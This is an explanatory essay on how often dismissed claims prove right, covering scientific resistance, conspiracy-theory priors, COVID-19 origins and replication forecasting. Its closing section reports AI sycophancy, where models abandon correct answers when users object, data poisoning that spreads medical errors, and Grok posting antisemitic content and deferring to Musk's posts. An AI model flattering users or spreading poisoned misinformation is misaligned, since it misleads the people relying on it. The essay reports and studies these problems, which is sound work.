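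Scholars have documented resistance to discoveries more carefully. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber described how scientists had resisted discoveries such as Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, for reasons including existing theories, religious beliefs and the discoverer's low standing. In 2009 Juan Miguel Campanario reported that 19 future Nobel laureates had met resistance from other scientists and 24 from journal editors or referees.

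Barber and Campanario both started from discoveries that succeeded, so their cases bear on how often correct ideas meet resistance rather than how often resisted ideas are correct. Campanario's cases cover fewer than one in ten of the more than 500 people who had won science Nobels by 2009, though many other laureates may never have written about their early rejections.

### Manuscripts that journals rejected

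In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study that did have a denominator, 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published somewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without peer review.

Missing all 14 papers is weak evidence of poor judgement, because the journals accepted only about 6 percent of submissions. Had they picked papers at random, they would have had about a 42 percent chance of missing all 14. Editors and reviewers did better than chance, since the manuscripts they rated poorly went on to collect fewer citations on average.

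A rejected manuscript is also only loosely comparable to a dismissed claim, because journals turn down papers that are dull or unsuitable as well as those that seem wrong. Citations measure influence rather than truth. Most of the rejected papers in the study were published elsewhere, so rejection by a leading journal is weak evidence against a paper, but the study cannot show how many of their conclusions were correct.

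### When an accepted claim falls, who was right?

When an accepted claim is overturned, the people who doubted it usually turn out to be right, but the reversal is little evidence for any alternative. Only about a fifth of the failed replications in the social sciences found an effect in the opposite direction, and a medical reversal shows only that a practice had no advantage. For example, critics were right that trimming torn knee cartilage did not help most patients, but the trials of that operation would not have supported someone who recommended magnets instead.

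When an accepted account is ruled out, how much more likely a rival becomes depends on the number of possible explanations. Only two governments could plausibly have ordered the Katyn killings, so evidence that cleared one implicated the other. A disease of unknown cause may have dozens of possible explanations, and ruling out the leading one makes each of the others only slightly more likely.

### Ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine

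Researchers could test dissenting COVID-19 treatments unusually quickly because so many patients were available for trials. The malaria drug hydroxychloroquine began as a mainstream idea. According to Kacew and colleagues, scientists first suggested it and leading US hospitals used it before President Trump promoted it. Many supporters kept recommending it after the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its authorisation in June 2020. A trial of 1,863 patients found no benefit for survival, and a trial of 491 people found none for symptoms. A meta-analysis found a higher risk of death among patients who took the drug.

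Ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, had less official support in the United States, but eight Latin American countries distributed it widely. Kacew and colleagues list eight trials that did not show a benefit, with about 3,300 patients in total and 1,358 in the largest. They count the results as reversals of official US advice. That seems wrong, because the US treatment guidelines never recommended ivermectin for routine use against COVID-19. The trials are better described as tests that a dissenting claim failed.

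Two famous cases, whether failures or vindications, are too few to establish a rate. One dissenting view about COVID-19 treatment did prove right. In early 2020, WHO advised against routinely giving patients steroids, and some doctors disagreed. That June, the British RECOVERY trial found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial found no benefit from the antibiotic azithromycin (7,763 patients), the gout drug colchicine (11,340) or the HIV drugs lopinavir and ritonavir (5,040).

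Most existing drugs that doctors tried against COVID-19 failed, regardless of who recommended them. Someone who heard in April 2020 that an existing drug cured the disease should therefore have given the claim a low probability before learning what officials thought of it.

### Do conspiracy theories deserve a low prior?

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of a secret plot, usually by powerful people. Some of these theories are true, as Watergate showed. But many people use the phrase only for theories they reject, and stop using it once a plot is confirmed. If confirmed plots drop out of the category, the share of conspiracy theories that are true will be close to zero by definition. A list of confirmed plots has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out the theories that were wrong, just as a list of vindicated mavericks leaves out the mavericks who were wrong.

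Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion. Karl Popper criticised what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the idea that plotters control most of what happens, arguing that plans rarely work out as intended. Charles Pigden replied in 1995 that hardly anyone holds such an extreme view, and that refuting it does not count against a claim about a particular plot.

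In 1999 Brian Keeley proposed five criteria for identifying conspiracy theories that nobody is justified in believing, but he admitted that they were not adequate, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His more influential argument concerned long-standing theories. If investigators and reporters have examined a theory for years without confirming it, a believer has to suppose that they are incompetent or part of the plot. Each addition to the plot means distrusting another institution, until the believer has little reason to trust anything.

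M Dentith and others argue that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) defends this view and builds on David Coady's point that nobody can calculate what share of conspiracies come to light, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Hagen adds that a plot may achieve its aim before anyone exposes it, but accepts that this matters less for old theories, where the question is whether the truth would have come out by now.

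He also doubts that a leak would settle the matter. E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer, claimed shortly before his death that he had been peripherally involved in a plot to kill President Kennedy, but his statement did not persuade most historians. People also make false confessions, and outsiders often cannot tell them from true ones.

Coady's point rules out confidence in any rate for the whole category, low or high. Keeley's argument doesn't depend on such a rate. In his argument, an unsuccessful search counts as evidence against a theory, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a theory starts with a 20 percent chance of being true. If an investigation would have exposed a real plot 90 percent of the time and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 percent. If it would have exposed the plot only 10 percent of the time, the probability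 falls to about 18 percent.

### How long can a secret last?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly a secret should come out. If *N* people know it and each has a probability *p* of giving it away in any year, the model is:

chance of exposure within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

He estimated *p* from three secrets that did come out, on the assumption that each had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it happened:

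| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of internet users by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest of these, Grimes calculated that a faked Moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure in under four years. A cover-up of vaccine dangers by the 22,000 staff of the WHO and the CDC would have reached a 95 percent chance in about 35 years. To keep the chance of exposure below 5 percent for a century, a plot could have no more than 125 members.

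Critics soon found mathematical errors. The original equations implied that the total chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. Grimes fixed the equations in *Correction* (2016) and noted that his conclusions had assumed a constant number of conspirators. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) also called the input values "completely unsupportable". Even with a constant number of conspirators, the model oddly implies that a plot involving everyone on Earth would need three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, because φ cannot exceed 1.

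The choice of cases matters more than the equations. Dentith pointed out that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance programme while working as a contractor. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret of the usual kind. Hagen thinks perhaps only a few hundred people would have needed to know that a Moon landing was fake.

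For a plot involving 300 people, the chance of exposure within fifty years is 6 percent with the lowest value of *p* and 97 percent with the highest. The model therefore gives almost no guidance about small plots unless someone can estimate *p* much better.

But Hagen's objection also affects the estimate of *p*, because a critic who counts only the insiders in an alleged plot has to do the same for the known plots. The lowest value is so low because Grimes counted every NSA employee as someone who knew about the surveillance. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, each was about 100 times as likely to reveal it as Grimes estimated. At that rate, a Moon hoax known to 300 people would almost certainly have come out within fifty years too.

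Similar secrets that are still hidden have the opposite effect, making the estimated rate of exposure too high. Nobody knows how many there are, but if there were nine for every one exposed within six years, the true rate would be less than a sixth of the estimate.

It may be more useful to ask who could have exposed a plot and what they stood to gain. Ted Goertzel noted in 2010 that Soviet astronomers tracked the Moon landing. Their government would gladly have revealed a hoax, so its silence is better evidence that the landing was real than any calculation based on the size of NASA's staff.

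### The origin of COVID-19

Experts initially dismissed the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Many now treat it as a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is true. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, China, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. In February 2020, a group of scientists writing in *The Lancet* condemned "conspiracy theories" suggesting that the virus did not have a natural origin. The next month, five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible.

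According to The Washington Times (2025), fact-checks in *The Washington Post* and *USA Today* also dismissed a possible leak as a "conspiracy theory", and neither newspaper published a correction. *The Washington Times* has a stake in this because the fact-checks were about its own story.

Some government analysts were already less certain. In May 2020 a team at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave "equal weight" to natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has sued for such records, reported in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* that the government released the assessment in June 2026.

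Taken literally, equal weight means a two-thirds chance of a laboratory origin. But that figure depends on how the team divided the possibilities. If it had split natural emergence into infection directly from bats and infection through another animal, equal weights would have given a laboratory origin a 50 percent chance. The team had shown that the Wuhan institute had the materials and skills for such an accident, but it had not shown that one had happened.

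Official positions then shifted. In early 2021, a joint WHO-China mission called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". That October, the US intelligence agencies described both a natural origin and a leak as plausible, according to Dawn. In June 2022, a new WHO advisory group recommended further investigating a possible laboratory accident, the first WHO-sponsored expert group to do so, according to Health Policy Watch.

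Fortune (2023) reported that the US Energy Department, previously undecided, had concluded with low confidence that a lab leak was the most likely origin of Covid-19. The FBI also favoured a leak, but most of the other agencies considered an infected animal more likely, according to Griffin (2023).

The CIA had been neutral until January 2025, when it too judged a leak more likely, again with low confidence. It had no new evidence but had reanalyzed existing intelligence, according to the Taipei Times (2025). John Ratcliffe, the new director who approved the release, had long supported the theory, but a source told NBC News that the CIA had completed the review before President Trump took office (HealthDay, *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low*). In 2026 a CIA officer, James Erdman, told a Senate committee that analysts had reached the same conclusion several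 times between 2021 and 2023 but that managers had overruled them. A CIA spokesperson called the testimony dishonest.

Scientists with relevant expertise mostly favour an animal origin for COVID-19. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 168 experts from 47 countries, mainly virologists and epidemiologists. On average they gave a natural origin a 77 percent chance and a research accident 21 percent. One in five thought an origin other than natural infection was at least 50 percent likely. Only 15 percent of the experts invited took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. But Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a similar estimate, 74 percent for a natural origin, from a separate group of more than 50 forecasters with good track records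 who had discussed the question for months.

The main evidence for an animal origin is that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. The biologist Michael Worobey put the chance of this happening by coincidence after a laboratory leak at 1 in 10,000, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). That is probably too low. The WHO advisory group thought an infected person might have brought the virus to the market, where it spread. If a virus that had escaped elsewhere had a 1 in 100 chance of first spreading noticeably at this market, the clustering would favour an animal origin by a factor of at most 100.

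WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) concluded that an animal origin was the best-supported explanation, although nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The advisory group could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared the health records of laboratory staff or the documents on safety procedures. The group found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and another resigned two weeks before publication.

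A genetic study published in 2026 made one version of the laboratory theory less likely. Researchers found none of the changes that viruses undergo when scientists grow them for long periods in cells or laboratory animals in the COVID-19 virus before it infected people, according to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*. Four of the study's authors had been paid as consultants or expert witnesses on COVID-19. Their method would not detect an accident in which a researcher caught an unaltered virus collected from bats.

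The same study did find signs of laboratory growth in the influenza virus that caused a pandemic in 1977. Scientists had long suspected a laboratory source, perhaps a failed vaccine trial, because the virus had hardly changed since the 1950s. If they are right, one of the four influenza pandemics since 1950 came from a laboratory. Among all known outbreaks of animal viruses in people, the share would be far smaller. Either group is a defensible reference class for COVID-19, but the two give very different prior probabilities of a laboratory origin.

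Politicians and scientists still describe the origin of COVID-19 as more settled than it is. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced government pages about the disease with one that presents a lab leak as the virus's true origin. That July, four of the five virologists who had rejected every laboratory scenario in 2020 published an article titled *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*.

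A count of dismissed claims should separate three claims about the origin of COVID-19. The claim that a laboratory accident was a plausible explanation has been vindicated, because WHO's advisers and most US agencies now accept that it deserves investigation. The claim that an accident caused the pandemic remains unresolved, though most relevant experts think it is probably false. The claim that scientists engineered the virus as a weapon has gained no support, and US intelligence agencies rejected it in 2021.

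## Which accepted claims are most likely to fall, and can anyone tell in advance?

Some accepted claims are much weaker than others, which an average failure rate doesn't show. Claims fail more often when the original statistics were weak or when only one circle of researchers has tested them. Experts correctly predict about three times out of four whether a published finding will replicate. Some early statistical models predicted replication fairly well, but several later automated systems did no better than guessing, and newer ones are still unreliable. Nearly all of this evidence concerns single findings, and nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters can tell which settled positions will fall.

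### Weak evidence and surprising results

The simplest warning sign is a p-value (the probability of data at least as extreme as the study's if no effect existed) that only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often a finding would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study with the same number of participants:

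| Original p-value | Economics experiments | Psychology | Social science in *Science* and *Nature* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| p-value needed for an 80% chance | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

Results near the threshold for statistical significance often combine a small real effect with a favorable chance variation that rarely recurs in a replication. Replication projects usually recruit more people than the original study did, which raises their success rates by about a third.

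A finding can be unlikely to replicate without being false. In the economics experiments, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has about a 16 percent chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers that chance to 2 percent, but a failed one raises it only to 21 percent, because small studies often miss real effects. For a result with the same p-value in the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, the chance is 76 percent before any replication.

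Surprising results are also more likely to be false. Suppose a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. A significant result is then 16 times as probable if the effect is real. If the effect had a 50 percent chance of being real beforehand, the result raises that to 94 percent, but a 10 percent chance rises to only 64 percent. Ioannidis (2005) used this reasoning in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* to argue that findings are less reliable when studies are small, when researchers test many possible relationships, and when many teams compete in a fashionable field.

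Even people without specialist training can predict to some extent which findings will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 prominent findings would hold up. They predicted 59 percent of the outcomes correctly, and 67 percent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

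### Prestigious journals and universities

In the fruit fly project, claims from prestigious sources failed more often:

| Source of the claim | Share challenged |
|---|---|
| Lower-impact journals | 5.8% |
| High-impact journals | 7.8% |
| *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* | 12.9% |
| Institutions outside the university ranking | 3.9% |
| Top-50 universities | 15.8% |

Claims in the three most famous journals had 2.4 times the odds of failure of claims in lower-impact journals. When the team considered journals and universities together, the ratio for journals fell to 1.6, with a range from 0.7 to 3.9, so the journal may make no difference. In the same analysis, claims from the top 50 universities had 3.6 times the odds of failure of claims from unranked institutions.

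Researchers check famous papers more often and so have more chances to find errors in them, but this explains little of the gap between journals. Among claims that someone had followed up, about 16 percent failed in the three famous journals and 8 percent in the lower-impact ones. A bigger problem is that the team chose some claims for testing partly because they had appeared in a leading journal without any follow-up. The 31 claims it tested because it found them suspicious made up nearly half of the project's failures, so its choices partly created the pattern it reported.

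A much larger study of drugs and genes, described below, found the opposite, that claims in prominent journals were somewhat more likely to replicate. An outsider should therefore not treat a journal's fame as a reason to trust or distrust a finding.

### How publication bias can establish a false claim

Repeated testing may fail to weed out false claims if journals publish mainly positive results. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of how this could happen in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*. In the model, researchers keep testing a claim, but readers see only the published results. Readers update their belief in the claim with Bayes' rule, mistakenly assuming that journals publish every result. The community accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it if belief rises above an upper limit, and rejects the claim if belief falls below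 a lower limit.

If the claim is false, the share of published tests that support it is:

α ÷ (α + (1 − α) × ρ)

Here α is the chance that a test of a false claim comes out positive, and ρ is how often negative results are published relative to positive ones. If α is 5 percent and ρ is 10 percent, about 34 percent of published tests support the false claim, although only 5 percent of all tests do.

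Suppose also that tests of true claims come out positive 80 percent of the time. The community starts out 50 percent confident in a claim, accepts it above 99 percent and rejects it below 1 percent. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 (80 divided by 5), and each negative result divides them by 4.75 (95 divided by 20). Starting from odds of 1:1, two positive results in a row raise the odds to 256:1, and the community accepts the claim. Three negative results in a row from the same starting point lower the odds to about 1:107, and the community rejects it. Mixed results prolong the testing.

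Across all possible sequences, a false claim has about a 43 percent chance of becoming an accepted fact, and a true claim is almost certain to become one. If half of all tested claims are false, about 30 percent of accepted facts will be false, even though readers were more than 99 percent sure of each one. If journals published all negative results, a false claim's chance of acceptance would fall to about 0.35 percent.

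A publication rate of 10 percent for negative results is realistic for at least some research. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that journals published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. Journals published another 5 negative trials as if they had been positive.

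Demanding more evidence does not always solve the problem. In a model by Nissen and colleagues, if too few negative results are published, each new paper on a false claim tends to increase readers' belief in it, even as the evidence accumulates. The model probably exaggerates the danger in fields where researchers know about publication bias and allow for it. Journals may also be more willing to publish a negative result once a claim is famous, because the result is then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this to the model, far fewer false claims became accepted facts.

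### Independent tests and closely knit communities

If publication bias were this strong everywhere, a long list of supporting papers would be weak evidence that a claim was true. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this on 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. They compared the claims with a large set of automated experiments, whose results had not passed through journals. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction, so about 50 percent would replicate by chance.

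The team concentrated on effects that were consistent across experimental conditions. Claims with little support, nearly all from a single paper, replicated 60 percent of the time. Those with the strongest support, about seven papers on average, replicated roughly 73 percent of the time, which is 45.5 percent more often than chance would predict. Claims with more published support were therefore more reliable, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the model.

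Supporting papers were much weaker evidence when they came from the same people. Two papers on the same claim agreed 99 percent of the time if they shared an author and 89 percent if they did not. Danchev and colleagues also measured how much a few researchers dominated the work on each claim. The odds of replication were 64 percent lower for claims where this dominance was greatest than for those where it was least. A claim with many supporting papers from one closely knit community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

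The study was observational, and closely knit groups may study effects that are harder to confirm. Still, the result supports Vickers's view that a lasting consensus needs a large and diverse community. Someone assessing an accepted claim can often check how diverse its support is without specialist knowledge, by looking at who wrote the supporting papers and whether they used different methods. But this requires more than one paper, and 89 percent of the claims in the study had only one.

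### How well people predict replications

SCORE asked hundreds of people to predict which social science claims would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants traded shares that paid out if a claim replicated, so the price served as a probability. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each claim and gave estimates, which the organisers combined. According to the Center for Open Science, the best measure from the markets was right 78 percent of the time, and the best from the groups was right 76 percent of the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that the team checked the experts' predictions against 132 replications.

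These figures somewhat overstate forecasters' accuracy, because each comes from the best of several ways of turning forecasts into verdicts. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* shows how much this choice can matter. It checked forecasts against 37 replications, and the accuracy of the repliCATS groups ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the measure, with a median of 68 percent. The median for the markets was 73 percent.

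Experts are better at ranking findings than at estimating how many will hold up. In *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (2024), the Center for Open Science describes a market in which 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. Researchers then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. The replication rate was 83 percent in the highest-priced group and 33 percent in the lowest-priced group.

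Forecasters tend to overestimate the overall replication rate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. Market prices implied that 70 percent would replicate, and a survey of the participants implied 65 percent, but only 16 of the 28 (57 percent) did. With so few experiments, the gap could be due to chance. But earlier markets had overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points on average, so experts probably trust published findings too much.

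Forecasting experience may matter less than one would expect. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), a study of research produced quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, beginners and experienced forecasters both predicted replicability better than chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

### How well machines predict replications

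Early results for automated forecasts were promising. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) trained statistical models on four replication projects and reported 70 percent accuracy on studies kept out of the training data. *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues) found in 299 replications that a paper's wording helped predict the outcome, even after accounting for its statistics and authors.

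Vu and Faridani showed that a forecast can do fairly well with very little information. Their formula uses a finding's p-value, the pattern of results in its field and the size of the planned replication. On 70 findings from earlier projects, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. That difference is too small to show that the formula is better, and the markets did better on the experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Both scores were only modestly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50 percent.

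SCORE's automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems designed to predict how experts would rate a claim. The systems' scores had roughly the same spread as the experts', but did not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not.

A system can be right about more than half of claims without telling apart those that will replicate and those that won't. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained computer programs on 402 past replications and let them trade on whether 30 new claims would replicate. The final prices all lay between 0.61 and 0.76, so the programs predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. When researchers traded alongside the programs, the prices moved slightly closer to the outcomes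 on average, but the market was right about only 16 claims.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened the problem to outside teams. It gave them past replication results and a set of new claims with their p-values and effect sizes where available. As the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) explains, teams could use language models or any other automated method. Each could submit up to three sets of predictions, and the comparison below uses its best set:

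| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the claims rated highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| Two | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| Three | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The last column compares the fifth of claims with the highest scores and the fifth with the lowest. According to the organisers' preprint, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51 percent in round one to 63 percent in round two. Teams received the round-one outcomes before round two. Both rounds drew on the SCORE programme, so teams may have learned partly what makes a study replicate and partly what was typical of that programme. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a workable way to assess research.

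### What went wrong in round three

The claims in round three came from a project on health behaviour rather than from SCORE. Teams knew the replication rates for earlier claims, which were 52 and 55 percent, but only 46 percent of the new claims replicated. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have anchored their predictions to the earlier rates.

A simple case shows how much this could have cost them. If a forecaster gives every claim the same probability *f*, and a share *r* of the claims replicate, the Brier score is:

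*r*(1 − *r*) + (*f* − *r*)²

When 46 percent of claims replicate, a forecaster who always answers 46 percent scores 0.248. One who always answers 55 percent, the old rate, scores 0.257, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Anchoring on the old rate could therefore have pushed a slightly useful model's score above 0.25, but it cannot explain some teams' much higher scores. Overconfidence probably raised scores more, since the claims that teams rated most likely to replicate did so far less often than predicted.

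The lower replication rate may be partly luck. At the earlier rates, about 22 of the 41 claims would have replicated. About 19 did, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. A base rate can mislead because the new group really is different or because it is too small to show its usual rate.

The penalty grows quickly as the groups differ more. Only 20 percent of the Brazilian biomedical experiments gave a significant result in the original direction. Someone who applied SCORE's rate of 49 percent to each experiment would have scored 0.244, compared with 0.16 for someone who knew the right rate. The ability to rank claims carried over better in the challenge. In round three, 61 percent of the highest-scoring claims replicated, compared with 29 percent of the lowest-scoring ones. A forecaster moving to a new field may therefore do best to keep the ranking and look for a new base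 rate.

### Tests of language models

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four language models answer as if they were participants in 14 studies, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. Nine of the studies had replicated with real people and five had not. The best model scored 77 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. If the researchers treated successful replications as the cases to find, always predicting success would have scored 78 percent. The models are now old, and three of the four were small.

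*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, predicting the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time, and human experts about 20 percent. But the experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly, as their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the results they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however confident they were. Much stronger models have since replaced the leading ones tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the models' accuracy figures are probably out of date.

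Language models can also check a finding directly instead of predicting whether it will hold up. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared the published results of SCORE studies with those that models obtained by reanalysing the original data. Human analysts had already reanalysed 84 of the same studies. Automated reanalysis could reveal, with little effort, that a conclusion depends on one team's choices, but it cannot replace a test on new data.

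## How do AI systems treat dismissed claims now?

When someone asks a language model about a claim that most authorities reject, the model usually gives the authorities' answer. It often drops that answer if the user objects, and it may treat a retracted paper as sound. Developers have published instructions on how their models should handle disputed claims. These instructions differ most on how far a model should trust official and mainstream sources.

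### Where a model's leaning comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so it tends to absorb what that text repeats. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. One large model correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions with ten relevant documents and over 55 percent of those with 10,000.

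Repetition is a poor measure of evidence, because 10,000 pages may all copy one agency's statement. Repetition can also favour a dismissed claim, since specialists seldom write about an obscure theory they consider wrong, and believers may have written most of the text on it. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing just 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread medical errors. The corrupted models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

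Developers then train the model on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, began partly as a guide for the workers who supply those judgements. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a set of written principles, *Claude's Constitution*, which the company says directly shapes their behaviour, though not always successfully.

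*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Training models on such preferences can also damage calibration. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after this kind of training.

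Many assistants also search the web before they answer, so their answers depend on what the search returns. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on disputed questions with conflicting web pages. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references. A model like that could easily favour the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism, which addresses the question directly and comes from a government agency.

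### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses the conflict between evidence and authority most directly. It says Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It also counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

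Under this rule Claude could reject the CDC's new text and keep the position that WHO's experts reaffirmed. It could also reject WHO's position if it judged the evidence to be against it, so the outcome depends on how well Claude judges evidence. Anthropic also argues for restraint because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than any one person could. If Claude wrongly rejected an accepted account, it would repeat the mistake in many conversations at once, much as one faulty accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful convictions in Britain.

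OpenAI's approach relies more on existing support for a claim. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to answer factual questions by emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, models should give each one attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidence. Widely accepted claims usually have strong evidence, but not always. In 2010 a medical society backed the drug pentoxifylline, but only one trial supported it, and a model following this rule would have had no instruction about whether acceptance or evidence mattered more.

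OpenAI also ruled out false balance. Its models should not refuse to discuss a topic merely because it is controversial, since OpenAI considers a refusal an implicit endorsement of the status quo. A model may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it should not try to persuade the user unless asked. Companies that build products on the model can override much of this.

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec more than once since then, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the latest version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest version with an older one and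 judged the two similar in philosophy and practice.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone furthest in telling a model to distrust mainstream sources. In 2025 its published instructions for the Grok chatbot on the social network X told the model to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That July, xAI added that Grok should assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as PolitiFact reported. The published text required such claims to be well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

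It is hard to say how much those instructions contributed. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that, in a posted explanation, Grok's account had blamed a different sentence, about not being afraid to offend people. That sentence was not in the instructions xAI had published, so outsiders may not have seen everything Grok was told.

A model can be sceptical of the media without being independent. Willison (2025) documented Grok searching for Musk's posts when a user asked about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI later told the model to base its answers on independent analysis instead of Musk's stated beliefs. According to VentureBeat, Grok had instructions earlier that year to avoid sources unflattering to Musk and President Trump. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making the change without approval.

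A more basic problem with instructing a model to distrust the media is that this gives it no evidence for the claims the media reject. Discounting a newspaper's report that a claim is false only removes one piece of evidence against the claim. A model that discounts newspapers but relies on posts on X has probably switched to worse sources.

### The US government's rule on truth-seeking

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". To count as truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". If a model breaks the rules and its supplier doesn't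 fix it in time, the agency can end the contract and make the supplier pay the cost of shutting the model down.

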